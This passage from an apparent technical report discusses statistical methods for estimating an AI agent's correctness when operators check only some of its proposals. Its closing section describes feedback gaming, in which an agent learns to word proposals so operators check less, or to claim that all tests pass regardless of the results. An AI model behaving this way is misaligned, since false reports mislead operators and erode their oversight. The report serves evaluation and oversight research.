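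*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) combines weighting with the correction for misclassification in a survey of HIV among 244 pregnant participants in East Africa. Nineteen refused the rapid test, and 12 of the other 225 (5.3%) tested positive. Weighting for the recorded differences between those who took the test and those who refused raised the figure to 5.4%. A separate validation study found that the test detected 94.1% of infections and gave a negative result for 96.9% of uninfected people. Correcting the weighted figure for these error rates lowered it to 2.5%.

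The standard error, a measure of the typical random error, was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. The validation study included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. The unweighted survey result would have given a prevalence of almost 6% if none of the 32 had tested positive, and a negative prevalence if two had.

*Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) reports that this method often gives negative estimates, and they also occur in evaluations of AI. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected figures were negative. The people who labelled items could also see the judge's verdict, which the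 paper acknowledges would bias their labels towards it. Reviewers who can see whether the operator approved a proposal may be swayed in the same way, which would make the operator seem more accurate than it is.

Fewer waved-through approvals make the correction more stable. With the checked verdicts, an analyst who estimated the operator's false approval rate at 35% or 45% instead of 40% would calculate a correctness of 82% or 78%. The same five-point mistake caused about twice as much error when the formula used all 1,000 verdicts, because the denominator was 0.2875 instead of 0.55.

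Even so, if only a few proposals have been labeled, it may be better to estimate the share of correct proposals directly from those labels than to use them to correct the verdicts. If the error rates in the example came from 80 correct and 20 wrong proposals, Rogan and Gladen's variance formula would give the corrected figure a standard error of about 7 points. An estimate from a reviewer who judged 100 randomly chosen proposals and ignored the verdicts would have a standard error of 4 points. The correction becomes worthwhile when a company can use the same error rates for many logs, which requires assuming that those rates don't change.

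*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states such an assumption openly. It used a classifier to sort 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers into similar and dissimilar, then applied the correction. The labelled set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so the paper assumes that the error rates carry over to those pairs, which it calls plausible but untested.

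Error rates can differ between kinds of proposal even within one log. Suppose the operator in the example missed 9 of the 12 wrong routine changes and 31 of the 88 wrong production changes. Its false approvals still come to 40% of the errors it checked, but the weighted and corrected estimate rises to 85% because each missed routine error counts 7.5 times. Estimating and correcting for error rates separately for each kind of change addresses this, but it takes more labels.

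### Doubly robust estimation

Weighting requires a model of what the operator checks. Another approach is to model correctness instead. The analyst uses the checked proposals to learn how often each kind is correct and then applies those predictions to everything. A doubly robust estimator combines the two, and it gives the right answer on average if either model is right. Let m(x) be the predicted probability that a proposal with recorded facts x is correct. The estimate is

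correctness = (1/N) × sum of [m(x) + C × (Y − m(x)) ÷ e(x)]

Every proposal contributes its prediction, and each checked proposal also contributes its prediction error (the observed outcome minus the prediction), divided by its propensity e(x). If the predictions are right, these errors average zero within each kind of proposal, so wrong propensities don't bias the estimate. If the propensities are right, the weighted errors estimate the average prediction error across all proposals, and adding them corrects for it.

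The running example shows both protections. In the table below, the wrong prediction model predicts 66.7% for every proposal, and the wrong propensity model sets the operator's checking rate at 30% for both kinds of proposal.

| Predicted correctness (production, routine) | Assumed propensity (production, routine) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 56%, 88% (right) | 80%, 13.3% (right) | 80% |
| 66.7%, 66.7% (wrong) | 80%, 13.3% (right) | 80% |
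| 56%, 88% (right) | 30%, 30% (wrong) | 80% |
| 66.7%, 66.7% (wrong) | 30%, 30% (wrong) | 66.7% |

For instance, if the predictions are wrong but the propensities are right, the predictions add up to 667 correct proposals. The weighted misses subtract 27 for production changes, which are correct less often than predicted, and add 160 for routine ones, which are correct more often.

When both models are slightly wrong, the remaining error for proposals with facts x is a product:

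(predicted correctness − true correctness) × (1 − true propensity ÷ assumed propensity)

If the prediction is 10 points too low and the true propensity is 90% of the assumed one, the estimate for that kind of proposal is only 1 point too low. This tolerance for error is probably the method's main practical advantage, since an analyst is unlikely to get either model exactly right.

The protection covers mistakes in how the analyst uses the recorded facts, but not missing facts. If operators check proposals because of something the log doesn't record, the checked proposals differ from unchecked ones with the same recorded facts. The predictions learned from the checked proposals are then wrong for the others, and the propensities are wrong too, so both models can fail together. The method also doesn't correct errors in Y when Y is an operator's verdict rather than the truth. Using verdicts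 in the example would give 84% again, and the analyst would still need the misclassification correction.

### Small propensities and clipping

An estimate can be right on average and still be far off in a particular log. Penn State illustrates this with three farms that together produce 42 units of wheat. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the total from two draws ranges from about 17 to 55, depending on which farms are sampled, though the average over all possible samples is exactly 42.

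The estimated total becomes more variable as propensities shrink. When checks are independent, a correct proposal with propensity e(x) adds (1 − e(x)) ÷ e(x) to the variance of the estimated total. That is 0.25 for a production change with a propensity of 80% and 6.5 for a routine change with a propensity of 13.3%. If the operator checked only 10 of the 750 routine changes, each correct one would add 74.

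Each of those 10 checked changes would count 75 times. If one of them were wrong instead of correct, the agent's overall estimated correctness would fall by 7.5 points. The standard error would rise from about 2.6 points with 100 routine checks to about 7.8 with 10, and checking all 250 production changes would hardly reduce it.

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N can make the estimate less variable. If the operator happens to check more routine changes than usual, the numerator and the denominator rise together. Schnabel and colleagues found that this often reduced random error while adding negligible bias, though it didn't help with every measure they tried. In the running example, the estimate stays the same because the weights already add up to 1,000.

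Clipping also sets a maximum weight, which has the same effect as raising the smallest propensities. In the case with 10 routine checks, capping the weights at 40 and dividing by their new sum reduces the standard error from 7.8 points to about 6.5. But routine changes, which are correct more often, then count for too little, so the estimate averages 75.7% instead of 80%. The combined error from bias and chance is almost the same as without the cap.

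Clipping is more useful when a few unusual proposals have very large weights and make up little of the agent's work. Schnabel and colleagues derive an error bound suggesting that it helps to overestimate small propensities when this reduces variability more than it adds bias. An analyst can calculate the reduction in variability from the log but not the bias, which depends on how often the rarely checked proposals are correct. Reporting the estimate at several caps at least shows how much it depends on the choice of cap. If the estimate keeps changing as the cap rises, a few proposals account for most of it.

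### Unrecorded reasons for checking

If the log in the example didn't distinguish production changes from routine ones, the analyst would assign every proposal a propensity of 30%. All the weights would be equal, so the estimate from true labels would be 66.7%, the same as without weighting, and the analyst couldn't detect the problem from the log.

It can help to record more about each proposal, such as the type of file, the size of the change, the operator's identity and the number of prompts already answered that day, since any of these could affect whether the operator checked it. For ratings and other feedback, the type of task matters too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, note that people often copy a satisfactory answer to a factual question but seldom copy part of an open-ended conversation, however much they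 like it. An analyst who treated copying as equally likely in both would underrate the conversations.

But an operator may check a proposal because something about it looks wrong, and even a more detailed log may not record what that was. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) simulated a similar problem in user feedback on about 10,000 language-model answers in 18 topics. It treated scores from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, as the truth, and by those scores 62.5% of the answers were satisfactory. When the chance of feedback depended only on the topic, weighting by topic came within 0.2 points of the true share. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, the raw share of positive feedback fell to 26.2%, and weighting by topic raised it only to 37.9%, about 25 points too low.

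The weights failed because, within each topic, the answers that received feedback were worse than those that didn't, and weighting by topic can't correct for that. The simulated users may be more lopsided than real operators, but the problem is general. When correctness itself affects which labels are missing, estimating it takes information or assumptions beyond the recorded facts.

### Kinds of proposal that nobody checks

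Weighting also fails when a propensity is zero, even if the log records every reason for checking. Suppose 100 of the 750 routine changes are edits to configuration files, which a settings rule approves automatically, so there are no checked edits to weight up. The analyst can estimate correctness for the other 900 proposals, but the 100 edits could be all correct or all wrong, which leaves a range of 10 percentage points in the agent's overall rate of correct proposals. A prediction model will still produce an estimate for the edits by extrapolating from other routine changes, but that estimate could be badly wrong.

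Similar gaps appear wherever experts all decide alike. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this makes the overlap condition unreasonable for much selectively labelled data. Outcomes never appear for the cases that experts find easiest to refuse. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so there may be no released murder defendants to learn from. Likewise, if every operator rejects commands that wipe a production database, there will be no record of what such a command would have done.

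Their remedy is to treat the experts' agreement as a label. It has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions from the recorded facts. This model has no missing labels, because every case has a decision.
2. Find the cases in which the predicted chance of the decision that reveals the outcome is very low, below 5% in their experiments. Fill in the outcome that the experts' decision implies.
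3. Weight the remaining cases with known outcomes by their inverse propensities, as before.

For an agent, the second step would mean marking a proposal as wrong if operators almost always reject proposals like it. The method assumes that experts are right about the kinds of cases they agree on, though they may disagree about all others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this on reports to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first report about each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which reports to investigate. The model predicted whether authorities would remove the child from the home within two years, an outcome known only for investigated reports. Filling in labels made no difference to the model's overall performance on the real data, probably because the call workers confidently dismissed very few kinds of report. The researchers then altered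 the data so that confident dismissals were common and always right. A model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on the dismissed reports in this altered data, and adding the filled-in labels fixed the problem.

That second experiment shows that the method can use expertise when it exists. It can't show that the call workers' agreement reflected expertise, because the researchers built expertise into the data. Scoring a model against filled-in labels has the same limitation, since any disagreement with the experts counts as the model's error. In a later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that observed data alone generally can't rule this out.

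The later paper also deals with apparent agreement that comes from a single person. If one engineer reviews every database migration, a model will predict the verdicts confidently, but it will have learned that engineer's habits. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore calculate how much each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted for slightly more. They accept a prediction as evidence of agreement only if no small group of experts dominates it.

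Operators' unanimous rejections suit this treatment better than their unanimous approvals, which may only mean that nobody looked at the proposals. Late in their sessions, the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved about 95% of the planted dangerous commands, so an analyst using a 5% threshold could have labeled those commands correct.

### When the agent changes

Propensities describe how operators treat a particular agent, so weights from one agent may be wrong for the next. Suppose a new version is correct as often as the old one on both kinds of change, but explains its production changes more convincingly, so the operator checks half of them instead of 80%. Of the 125 production changes checked, 70 are correct. An analyst who kept the old weights would count those 70 as 87.5 instead of 140, and the estimate from true labels would fall from 80% to about 75% because the operator checked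 fewer changes.

Estimating new propensities for each version solves this if the log records which proposals the operator checked. It won't help if the new version does kinds of work that nobody has checked yet, or if the operator starts to rely on cues that the log doesn't record. Morandi and Viswanathan propose watching for changes in the mix of topics, changes in quality within a topic, and requests that fit no existing topic. They haven't tested how reliably these signals work on real traffic.

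The operator's error rates can also change, because some agents make mistakes that are harder to spot. Fiedler (2026) studied this with language models as judges in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On a set of biology questions, one judge was only 9 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one when it graded Google's Gemma 3, but 38 points more likely when it graded Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can therefore reverse their ranking, and in one of Fiedler's comparisons the corrected result favoured the less accurate model with high confidence.

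The same can happen with operators. Suppose a second agent is correct 75% of the time, but its errors are subtler, and the operator approves 60% of the wrong proposals they check instead of 40%. An operator who checked everything would approve 86.25% of this agent's proposals. Correcting that figure with the operator's error rates on the first agent's proposals gives 84%, so the second agent appears to beat the first, which is correct 80% of the time. Using the operator's error rates on the second agent's proposals gives 75%.

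Fiedler recommends measuring error rates separately for each model before deciding whether to share them across models, and warns that finding no clear difference doesn't make sharing safe. A company that updates its agent every few weeks would therefore have to label a new batch of proposals for each version, which would use up much of the saving that made verdicts attractive.

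## Estimating correctness when the reasons for checking are unrecorded

If an operator checks proposals because of hunches that the log doesn't record, the labels may be missing not at random, meaning that the chance of a label depends on whether the proposal is correct, even among proposals with the same recorded facts. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) points out that no method can then guarantee an unbiased estimate without further assumptions or information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact results only when the recorded facts explain the selection, and gives ranges when the decision-maker knew more than the record contains.

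### The range without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, known as partial identification, from the late 1980s. Suppose a reviewer has established that 200 of the 300 checked proposals were correct, but nobody knows whether the other 700 were. The agent's accuracy could then be anywhere from 20%, if all 700 were wrong, to 90%, if all were right. The range is 70 percentage points wide because 70% of the proposals have no label. Collecting ten times as many proposals would not narrow it if the operator still checked only 30% of them.

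Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, write the problem in a form that makes the missing piece explicit. In the terms used here:

correctness = correctness of checked proposals + share unchecked × gap

The gap is the percentage of unchecked proposals that are correct minus the percentage of checked proposals that are correct. In the example, it is 85.7% − 66.7% = 19 points, so the formula gives 66.7% + 0.7 × 19% = 80%. The analyst knows everything in the formula except the gap. Propensity weighting assumes that the gap is zero among proposals with the same recorded facts. Rambachan and colleagues instead have the analyst choose a plausible range for the gap, which gives a range for the percentage of all proposals that are correct.

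| Assumption about the unchecked proposals | Possible correctness |
|---|---|
| None | 20–90% |
| Wrong no more often than the checked ones | 66.7–90% |
| Wrong no more often than checked ones of the same kind | 80–90% |
| Wrong between half and twice as often as checked ones of the same kind | 70–85% |
| Wrong exactly as often as checked ones of the same kind | 80% |

The second and third assumptions fit an operator who checks whatever looks most suspicious. For that operator, the weighted estimate of 80% is a minimum. But some operators check short, familiar changes because those are quick to read, and approve confusing ones without checking them. For these operators, the estimate could be too high.

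The fourth assumption allows for either habit, but an analyst has to choose the multiples. Instead of defending a particular choice, the analyst can ask how far off the usual assumption would have to be before a conclusion failed. In the example, the claim that the agent is correct at least 75% of the time holds unless unchecked proposals are wrong more than 1.5 times as often as checked ones of the same kind. Rambachan and colleagues call this the breakdown level. They calculated one for personal loan applications to an Australian bank. A credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes if one ignored hidden differences between people who did and didn't get loans. The breakdown level is how large those differences would have to be before that advantage could disappear. People who know the bank still have to judge whether differences that large are likely.

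A second measurement that exists for every case can also narrow the range. For example, lenders may know whether a rejected applicant defaulted on a credit card. For an agent, the second measurement could be a set of automated tests that runs on every proposal. Suppose the tests are right about 85% of the checked proposals, and 8% of the unchecked proposals fail them. If the tests are also right about 85% of the unchecked proposals, between 7% and 23% of the unchecked proposals are wrong, and the agent's overall correctness is between about 74% and 85%.

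The weakest assumption is that the tests are equally reliable in both groups. Tests that mostly err by missing subtle faults will be right more often where faults are rarer. Such tests could be right on 85% of the checked proposals and well over 90% of the unchecked ones.

### Contraction

Operators differ in how readily they approve proposals, so one might reject a proposal that another would have approved. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction, a method that uses these differences to compare an algorithm with human decision-makers. In this version of the problem, a released defendant in the bail setting corresponds to a proposal that an operator approves and somebody later examines, so the missing labels are those of rejected proposals rather than unchecked ones.

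In an invented example, a company sends 1,000 proposals at random to each of three operators and establishes whether every approved proposal was correct.

| Operator | Approved, correct | Approved, wrong | Rejected | Possible correctness of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 810 | 90 | 100 | 81–91% |
| B | 825 | 25 | 150 | 82.5–97.5% |
| C | 740 | 60 | 200 | 74–94% |

The company wants to know whether an automatic reviewer would let through fewer errors than operator C, who approves 80% of proposals. Contraction takes four steps:

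1. Take the cases of the most lenient operator, A, who approved 900.
2. Have the reviewer rank those 900 by how likely they are to be wrong.
3. Reject the 100 riskiest, which brings the approval rate down to 80%.
4. Count the errors among the remaining 800 and divide by all 1,000 proposals.

If 50 of the 100 newly rejected proposals were wrong, 40 errors remain, a rate of 4%, compared with operator C's 6% at the same approval rate. The company can repeat the calculation at an 85% approval rate to compare the reviewer with operator B. If the 50 riskiest proposals include 30 errors, 60 remain, and the reviewer's rate is 6%, much worse than B's 2.5%.

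The comparison is valid only if the operators receive similar proposals, which random assignment ensures, apart from chance differences. If A handled only documentation, the 4% might reflect easier work rather than the reviewer's skill.

Contraction can only remove approvals, so it also can't test an approval rate above that of the most lenient person. To test a rate of 95%, the company would need the outcomes of 50 proposals that A rejected, and those never ran.

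Even at 80%, the result describes operator A and the reviewer working together, because everything A rejected stays rejected. Working alone, the reviewer might approve 30 of A's 100 rejections and reject 30 proposals that A approved. If 8 of the proposals it rejected were wrong, 32 known errors would remain, plus anywhere from 0 to 30 among the proposals it approved that A had rejected. The reviewer's own error rate would then be somewhere between 3.2% and 6.2%, which might be no lower than operator C's. Contraction gives a precise figure for the reviewer alone only by assuming that it would also have rejected everything A did. For this reason, Rambachan and colleagues describe contraction's estimate as a single point from the range of values that fit the data.

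Most companies couldn't apply contraction to their existing logs, because an agent usually shows its proposals to the person who set the task, so operators see different work. Random assignment would be easier with a shared queue, such as permission requests from agents running in the background. The software would have to pick the operator after the agent has written the proposal, because an operator's instructions influence what the agent proposes. Somebody would have to examine each operator's approved proposals equally thoroughly. The most lenient operator would also need a long record, since with 100 proposals instead of 1,000, the 4% would be based on only four errors.

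An operator who approves almost everything without reading makes an agent's correctness easier to estimate, because almost everything runs and leaves an outcome to check. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a company that established the outcome of every approved command would know the agent's correctness on those prompts to within 3 points, without assuming anything about the rejected commands. For plans, which users reject 39% of the time, the range would be 39 points wide. With permission prompts, finding out what the approved commands did is a bigger difficulty than the rejections.

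### Combining several operators

Contraction scores the reviewer using only one operator's cases. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use all operators' cases by treating the decision-maker's identity as an instrumental variable, which influences the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Their method assumes that operators differ in what they approve, that the assignment of proposals to operators is unrelated to whether the proposals are correct, and that the choice of operator affects only whether a label appears, not what the label is. An operator who quietly repairs faulty proposals after approving them would violate the third assumption.

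Under these assumptions, the agent's correctness is the same for every operator, so it must lie within the range given by each operator's cases. It is at least the largest share of cases that any operator correctly approved, and at most 100% minus the largest share that any operator wrongly approved. In the table, B's 825 correct approvals set the lower limit at 82.5%, and A's 90 wrong ones set the upper limit at 91%. Both the careful operator and the careless one narrow the range. If the lower limit were clearly above the upper one, at least one assumption would be false.

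A single answer takes another assumption. With two operators, the exact formula is

correctness = difference in correct approvals ÷ difference in approvals

For A and C, that gives (810 − 740) ÷ (900 − 800), or 70%, which is outside the range of 82.5% to 91%. The formula in effect measures correctness among the extra proposals that A approves and C doesn't, and these are likely to be the doubtful ones. It would be right for all proposals if A's extra leniency were unrelated to hidden signs of error, for instance if A approved an additional tenth of every sort of proposal, good or bad. Chen, Li and Mao prove that their exact formula holds only under a condition of this kind, which they consider often implausible in practice.

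They compared the two approaches on records of 10,459 home loans, with ten simulated loan officers deciding which repayment outcomes to reveal. Classifiers trained on the ranges predicted more accurately than classifiers trained on the exact formula, even when the simulation made the exact formula valid. They suspect the formula did worse because it requires a ratio that is hard to estimate. Propensity weighting on the recorded facts did about as well as no correction.

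Another way to get a single answer is to extrapolate. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* starts from a supremely lenient judge, who releases nearly everyone. If cases were assigned to this judge at random, the misconduct rate among the people released would be close to the rate for all defendants. Where no such judge exists, researchers can extend the trend in misconduct rates from stricter to more lenient judges. In the example, C approves 80% of actions and 92.5% of those approvals are correct, while A approves 90% and 90% of those are correct. A straight line through these two points gives 87.5% for an operator who approves everything. This estimate depends on leaving out B, whose approvals are 97% correct, far from the line. The method assumes that a trend exists and continues beyond the most lenient real person, which is easier to believe with dozens of judges than with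 three operators.

All of these methods learn from cases that people decide differently. For commands that every operator rejects, an analyst would have to assume that the operators are right, as De-Arteaga and colleagues do.

### Facts from outside the log

Sometimes people know things about the whole population that the records don't contain. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) uses such facts to estimate disease risk in patients whom doctors never tested. Its model splits a patient's risk into a part explained by recorded data and a part explained by unrecorded factors, such as how ill the patient looks. The chance of a test rises with total risk but also depends on other things, such as screening policy.

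One version of this model is equivalent to a correction that the economist James Heckman introduced in the 1970s. In principle, it can separate hidden risk from testing habits, but only by relying on assumptions about how the hidden factors are distributed, and data can seldom confirm those assumptions. Balachandar and colleagues therefore add two constraints. The prevalence constraint uses public health statistics to set how common the disease is in the whole population. The expertise constraint assumes that doctors know enough to ignore certain irrelevant facts when deciding whom to test. For instance, it may assume that height affects who is tested for cancer only through its effect on cancer risk.

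The model was applied to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health database. About half had a mammogram in the next ten years, and 3% of those had a cancer diagnosis. The prevalence constraint set the rate for all the women at 2%, so the rate among untested women had to be about 1%. Without that constraint, the model estimated that the risk of breast cancer rises with age and then falls, which contradicts the medical evidence. The UK doesn't routinely screen women under 50, so younger women who have a mammogram tend to have a reason for concern, and the model had wrongly extended their high risk to untested women of the same age. With the constraint, the estimated trend was more accurate.

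Some of the untested women returned for a later visit, which allowed a partial check. By then, cancer had been diagnosed in 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk and 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest. This supports the ranking for the women who returned, but they may differ from those who didn't.

For an agent, the prevalence constraint would be its overall rate of correct proposals, which is what the evaluator wants to estimate, and public statistics don't include it. The constraint becomes useful once the company has estimated that rate from an audit sample and wants to know which kinds of work contain the errors. If the audit shows that 80% of the 1,000 proposals are correct, then 600 of the 700 unchecked ones must be correct, and the model can estimate how those 600 divide among file types or tasks.

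The expertise constraint requires a fact that affects checking only through the risk of error. A file's programming language might qualify if all the operators know that language equally well. The number of prompts an operator has already answered that day would not qualify, because operators check less as they tire, whatever the risk.

### Thumbs-up, thumbs-down and silence

With user ratings, even knowing how many answers received no rating doesn't reveal how many users are satisfied. Suppose 1,000 answers on one topic receive 30 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. Any of these groups of users could have produced those counts:

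| Users who are satisfied | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 8.6% |
| 60% | 5% | 15% |
| 90% | 3.3% | 60% |

Three rates are unknown, and there are only two counts to estimate them from. With a hundred times as many answers, an analyst would know the counts very precisely but still could not choose between the rows.

Morandi and Viswanathan, whose simulation showed how weighting by topic can fail, try to address this problem with prior knowledge about how people rate. Software first groups conversations into topics by the similarity of their text. A selection model then estimates how often answers on each topic receive feedback, and a quality model estimates how often that feedback is positive. When a topic has few ratings, both models move their estimates for it towards the average for all topics. The final figure weights each topic by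 its share of all conversations rather than its share of the ratings.

The basic version assumes that, within a topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate. In the simulation, 62.5% of answers were satisfactory, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to rate. The basic version estimated that 36% were satisfactory. Three other versions allowed the two groups to differ in how likely they were to rate, but included little information about how likely each group was. They estimated 85%, 30% and 37%. All four estimates were off by between 22 and 33 percentage points.

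The fifth version adds two priors, which are starting beliefs that the data can revise. One is that satisfied users rate about 7% of answers, and the other is that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate. It estimated 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the test with different limits on how much more likely dissatisfied users could be to rate:

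| Greatest ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied rating rates | Error of raw average | Error after weighting by topic | Error with priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 0.2 points | 12.5 points |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

With the priors, the estimate stays within 4 to 13 points of the truth. The raw average is off by 25 to 43 points according to the paper's abstract, but by as little as 2.5 in the detailed results. When both groups were equally likely to rate, the priors made the estimate worse because they corrected for a bias that didn't exist.

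These results probably make the method look better than it is. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated all the feedback, and in their simulation nobody gave a good answer a thumbs-down. The simulator drew the rates at which satisfied users left ratings from between 2% and 12%, so the average was 7%, the same as the centre of the prior. The researchers also dropped 49% of the answers because the software couldn't assign them to a topic.

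Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company take its priors from a dashboard, which shows thumbs-up as a share of all answers. That share depends on both how many users are satisfied and how often satisfied users rate. They separate the two by assuming that about half of users are satisfied, and argue that the priors are loose enough to absorb the error if the true figure is between 30% and 70%. A company with a very good product would be outside that range and start from badly wrong priors. For example, if there are two thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, dissatisfied users are twice as likely to rate as satisfied users when half of users are satisfied, but 18 times as likely when 90% are.

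Their paper opens with an example of this, a deployed system whose feedback was 34% positive although its true quality was 83%. The figures come from an earlier publication that Morandi co-wrote on the same method, not from the new experiment. Across all users, they imply that dissatisfied users were between nine and ten times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones. An analyst who assumed a ratio of 2.5 would have estimated the true quality at about 56%.

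Testing which model fits the ratings best doesn't solve the problem either. The basic version and the version with priors predicted the simulated feedback about equally well, but the basic version's estimate was off by 26 points and the other's by 8. In 50 repetitions with new random draws, the basic version's 95% intervals were typically about 6 points wide and never contained the true value. With the priors, the intervals always contained it but were typically 40 points wide.

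### Copies without complaints

When copying an answer is the only feedback, there is no equivalent of a thumbs-down. A user who doesn't copy may be unhappy, or may simply have read the answer and moved on. Wang and colleagues designed a method called ImplicitRM to train a reward model on such data. A reward model is a program that scores answers, and developers use its scores to train other models. ImplicitRM treats a copy as the product of two hidden yes-or-no facts:

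copy = satisfied × willing to act

This puts every answer into one of four groups:

| | Willing to act | Not willing to act |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Copied | Not copied |
| Dissatisfied | Not copied | Not copied |

A user who copied an answer must have been both satisfied with it and willing to act. For an answer that nobody copied, the method estimates the probability of each of the other three combinations of satisfaction and willingness. Suppose it predicts that a user has a 60% chance of being satisfied with an answer and a 50% chance of being willing to act. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance that the user copies the answer, and a 70% chance that they don't. There is also a 30% chance that the user is satisfied but unwilling to act, so the probability that a user who didn't copy the answer was satisfied is 30 ÷ 70, or 43%.

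In general, let p be the predicted chance of satisfaction and t the predicted chance of acting. The estimated probability s that the user was satisfied is 1 if they copied the answer and p(1 − t) ÷ (1 − pt) if they didn't. Training then adjusts the reward model to reduce

loss = −average of [s × log p + (1 − s) × log(1 − p)]

This is the ordinary loss for a yes-or-no prediction, except that s replaces the unknown true label. In the example, an uncopied answer counts as 43% good instead of bad. A matching loss trains t. The method alternates between estimating the groups and updating the two predictions.

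Wang and colleagues prove that if the group probabilities are right, this loss equals, on average, the loss they would calculate if they knew whether each user was satisfied. This guarantee is limited because the group probabilities come from p and t, the predictions the method is trying to learn.

They tested ImplicitRM on three public collections of rated answers by hiding the ratings and simulating copies. The scores below are R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain.

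| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied answer as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best propensity-based method | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Best other method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three, though other methods had a smaller average absolute error on the first two. Its lead over the propensity methods is large partly because those methods were designed for explicit ratings, and the researchers had to count every uncopied answer as bad to use them. The "other" methods already allow for some uncopied answers being good, and ImplicitRM beats the best of them by only about 0.03 to 0.05.

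The simulated users are also simpler than real ones. Real users' chance of acting depends on the type of task, but the simulated users' chance depended instead on whether the answer was good. This dependence on answer quality also conflicts with the assumption in Wang and colleagues' derivation that satisfaction and willingness to act are unrelated once the text of the prompt and answer is known.

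With real users, it is unclear what would make the group probabilities right. The data show only how often people copy each kind of answer. A copying rate of 30% could mean that 60% of people are satisfied and half of those act, that 30% are satisfied and all of them act, or that everyone is satisfied and 30% act. The formulas for p and t are also symmetrical, so swapping the two predictions would fit the data equally well, and nothing in the loss makes p represent satisfaction and t willingness to act. The split that training produces therefore depends on the starting values and the design of the networks as well as on the data.

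Statisticians working on data with no confirmed negatives define the propensity as the chance that a true positive receives a label, given its features. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* gives the example of sick people, whose chance of seeing a doctor depends on how much money they have and how severe their symptoms are. Estimating that chance requires some knowledge of the sick people who did not see one.

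For copies, the equivalent is knowing how many satisfied users didn't copy. The company could estimate this by asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied, provided that most of them answered. Making the copy button more prominent for a random half of users wouldn't be enough. If 36% of that half copied, compared with 30% of the other half, the company would learn that the change made satisfied users 1.2 times as likely to copy, but not how many users were satisfied.

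## What agents learn when verdicts are the reward

Companies estimate user satisfaction from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and copied answers largely to train agents to increase it. But training reinforces whatever raises the score, including changes that don't improve the work.

### What raises the approval rate

In the running example, the agent is correct 80% of the time and the operator approves 93% of its 1,000 proposals. The table shows how four possible changes in the agent would affect the approval rate if the operator otherwise behaved as before.

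| Change in the agent | Correct | Approved | Wrong but approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 93.0% | 140 |
| Fixes 20 errors, spread evenly | 82% | 93.6% | 126 |
| Fixes 20 errors the operator was catching | 82% | 94.9% | 140 |
| Fixes 20 errors nobody was checking | 82% | 93.0% | 120 |
| Uses wording that halves checking | 80% | 96.5% | 170 |

Fixing 20 errors evenly adds about 0.6 points to the approval rate. Wording that leads the operator to check half as many proposals adds 3.5 points, although the work is no better and 30 more errors are approved. To gain 3.5 points through correctness alone, the agent would have to get 92% of its proposals right.

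Both the reward and the number of false approvals also depend on which errors the agent stops making. Fixing errors that nobody was checking for prevents the most false approvals but earns no reward, because the operator was approving those proposals anyway. The agent earns the most reward by fixing errors the operator was already catching, which saves the operator some work but prevents no false approvals.

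Less checking also weakens the reward for later improvement. With the operator's original habits, each extra percentage point of correctness raises the approval rate by 0.29 points, but once checking has halved, the gain is only 0.14 points. An agent could then be correct only 56% of the time and still keep its original 93% approval rate.

Researchers use the term "feedback gaming" when an agent gets better verdicts without doing better work. This can happen without any intent to deceive. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train on rewards, the agent produces varied responses, a program scores them, and small adjustments to the agent make high-scoring responses more likely. Suppose the agent sometimes asks the operator to check a database query and sometimes writes that all tests pass. If operators approve more often when they read that all tests pass, training will make the agent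 write it more often, whether or not the tests passed, because the adjustments depend only on the score.

### When part of the work is out of sight

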